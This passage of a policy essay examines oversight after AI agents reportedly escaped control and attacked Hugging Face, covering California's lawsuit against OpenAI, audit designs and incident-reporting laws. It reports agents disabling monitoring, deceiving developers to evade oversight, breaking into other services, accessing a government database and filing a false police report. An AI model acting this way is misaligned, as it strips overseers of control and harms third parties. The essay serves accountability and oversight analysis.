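The two companies also described the damage differently. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that nobody's data was involved.

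### California v. OpenAI

State attorneys general had already pressed OpenAI for information, as Attorney General Sunday's office reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI violated California's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. No court has yet tested his claims.

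Much of the case rests on what OpenAI has written or said about itself.

| OpenAI's statement | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| Its sandboxes were secure and its monitoring robust | The assurances misled customers and the public |
| The Preparedness Framework calls for continuous monitoring | The company didn't follow its own policy |
| It told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents |
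| It reported in October that agents could disable monitoring | Its promises about safety are deceptive |
| It published research in November finding more capable models harder to supervise | The danger continues |

If the figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. But the comparison depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and 700 agents attacking another company might each count as one incident. Without a shared definition, a company could report fewer incidents than its rivals either because it was safer or because it counted more narrowly.

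The two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack and would keep working with the attorney general, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic did report similar escapes, which supports his point about the industry, but a common problem doesn't excuse a false assurance about it.

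The financial risk is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who received a misleading assurance, they would total $5 billion. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes, which could matter more than either sum.

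Four nonprofit groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, brought a broader case in the same court under the same unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies of violating that law. Its examples include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want court orders rather than penalties.

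These suits give developers another reason to write vaguely. OpenAI might have kept its October and November publications private if it had expected them to appear in a complaint. But Bonta also criticizes the company for what it left out, so withholding information is also risky. A developer that did what it promised would have much less reason to worry about either lawsuit.

### Who could have checked the monitoring?

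In November several European groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties on AI providers depend on the providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results itself, Uuk reports. Outside auditors could do some of this checking, but every method has drawbacks.

| Method | Who pays | What the checker sees | Main threat to independence |
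|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Usually the company | Records relevant to the company's own framework | The company wrote the standard |
| Frontier audit | Usually the company | Confidential systems and practices | The company may choose the auditor |
| Platform audit under the Digital Services Act | The platform | Data and premises needed for the audit | The platform chooses the auditor |
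| Incident report | The company | What the company knows and decides to report | The company judges its own incident |
| AI Office evaluation | The public | Whatever the Office has the law and staff to obtain | Reliance on developers for expertise |

A compliance review is the simplest of these. Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that an independent party check whether a company is following its own framework. A reviewer at OpenAI could have asked to see the continuous monitoring and which experiments it covered, which would have been a far better test than rating the framework's wording. Homewood and colleagues recognize that reviews add cost, create security risks and may damage a company's reputation. A review also can't correct a framework with weak requirements, because it only checks whether the company kept the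 promises it chose to make.

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The higher levels depend on deep access to confidential material, which gives thieves another organization to break into, so the auditor needs security close to the developer's own.

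Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. An audit by ten specialists working full time for twelve weeks at $400 an hour would cost $1.92 million, about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.02% for one with $10 billion. Finding the specialists may be harder, because the people best able to audit frontier laboratories often work for them.

Auditors also have to decide what to look at. If a developer runs 40,000 agent experiments in a year and 80 end in a loss of control, an auditor who examines 200 at random has only a 33% chance of seeing at least one of the 80. Examining about 1,500 would raise the chance to 95%. An auditor could learn more by staging an escape and timing how long the staff take to notice, since that tests the monitoring system directly.

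Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit could find that a company lacks the monitoring it promised, months before an agent exploits the gap, but it can't stop an attack that lasts two and a half days.

### Lessons from platform audits and smokestacks

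The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can't make its fee depend on the result, sell related services to the platform around the time of the audit, or keep the job for more than ten years in a row. The platform must then publish the report and explain what it will do about the recommendations.

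The first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, gave outsiders new information about internal procedures. But some auditors declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps on the most disputed subjects. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that the Commission had opened two years earlier, before any auditor had reported. Daphne Keller, in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), worries that audits push platforms toward decisions that are easy to count and standardize. An AI developer could similarly run tests that produce neat numbers instead of the ones most likely to expose a problem.

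The independence rules leave the main conflict of interest in place, because the platform still picks the auditor and can pick another next time. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this conflict through an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

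The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. This is unusually good evidence because the plants were chosen at random. Smoke is easier to remeasure than a model's willingness to deceive, but a regulator could still assign auditors to AI developers and have a second team rerun some of their tests.

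### Incident reports in California and New York

Incident reports cost less than audits and concern harm that has already happened. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a developer discovers a serious cyberattack by its model on March 1, 2027, and the event is reportable in each jurisdiction, the developer must report it to New York by March 4, the EU by March 6 and California by March 16.

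The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fortune puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California, even though it is one of the largest known escapes by AI agents.

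Reports from outsiders can also help check a developer's records. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack, and in September outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the same office that developers report to, so a regulator that heard from a victim but not from the developer could ask why.
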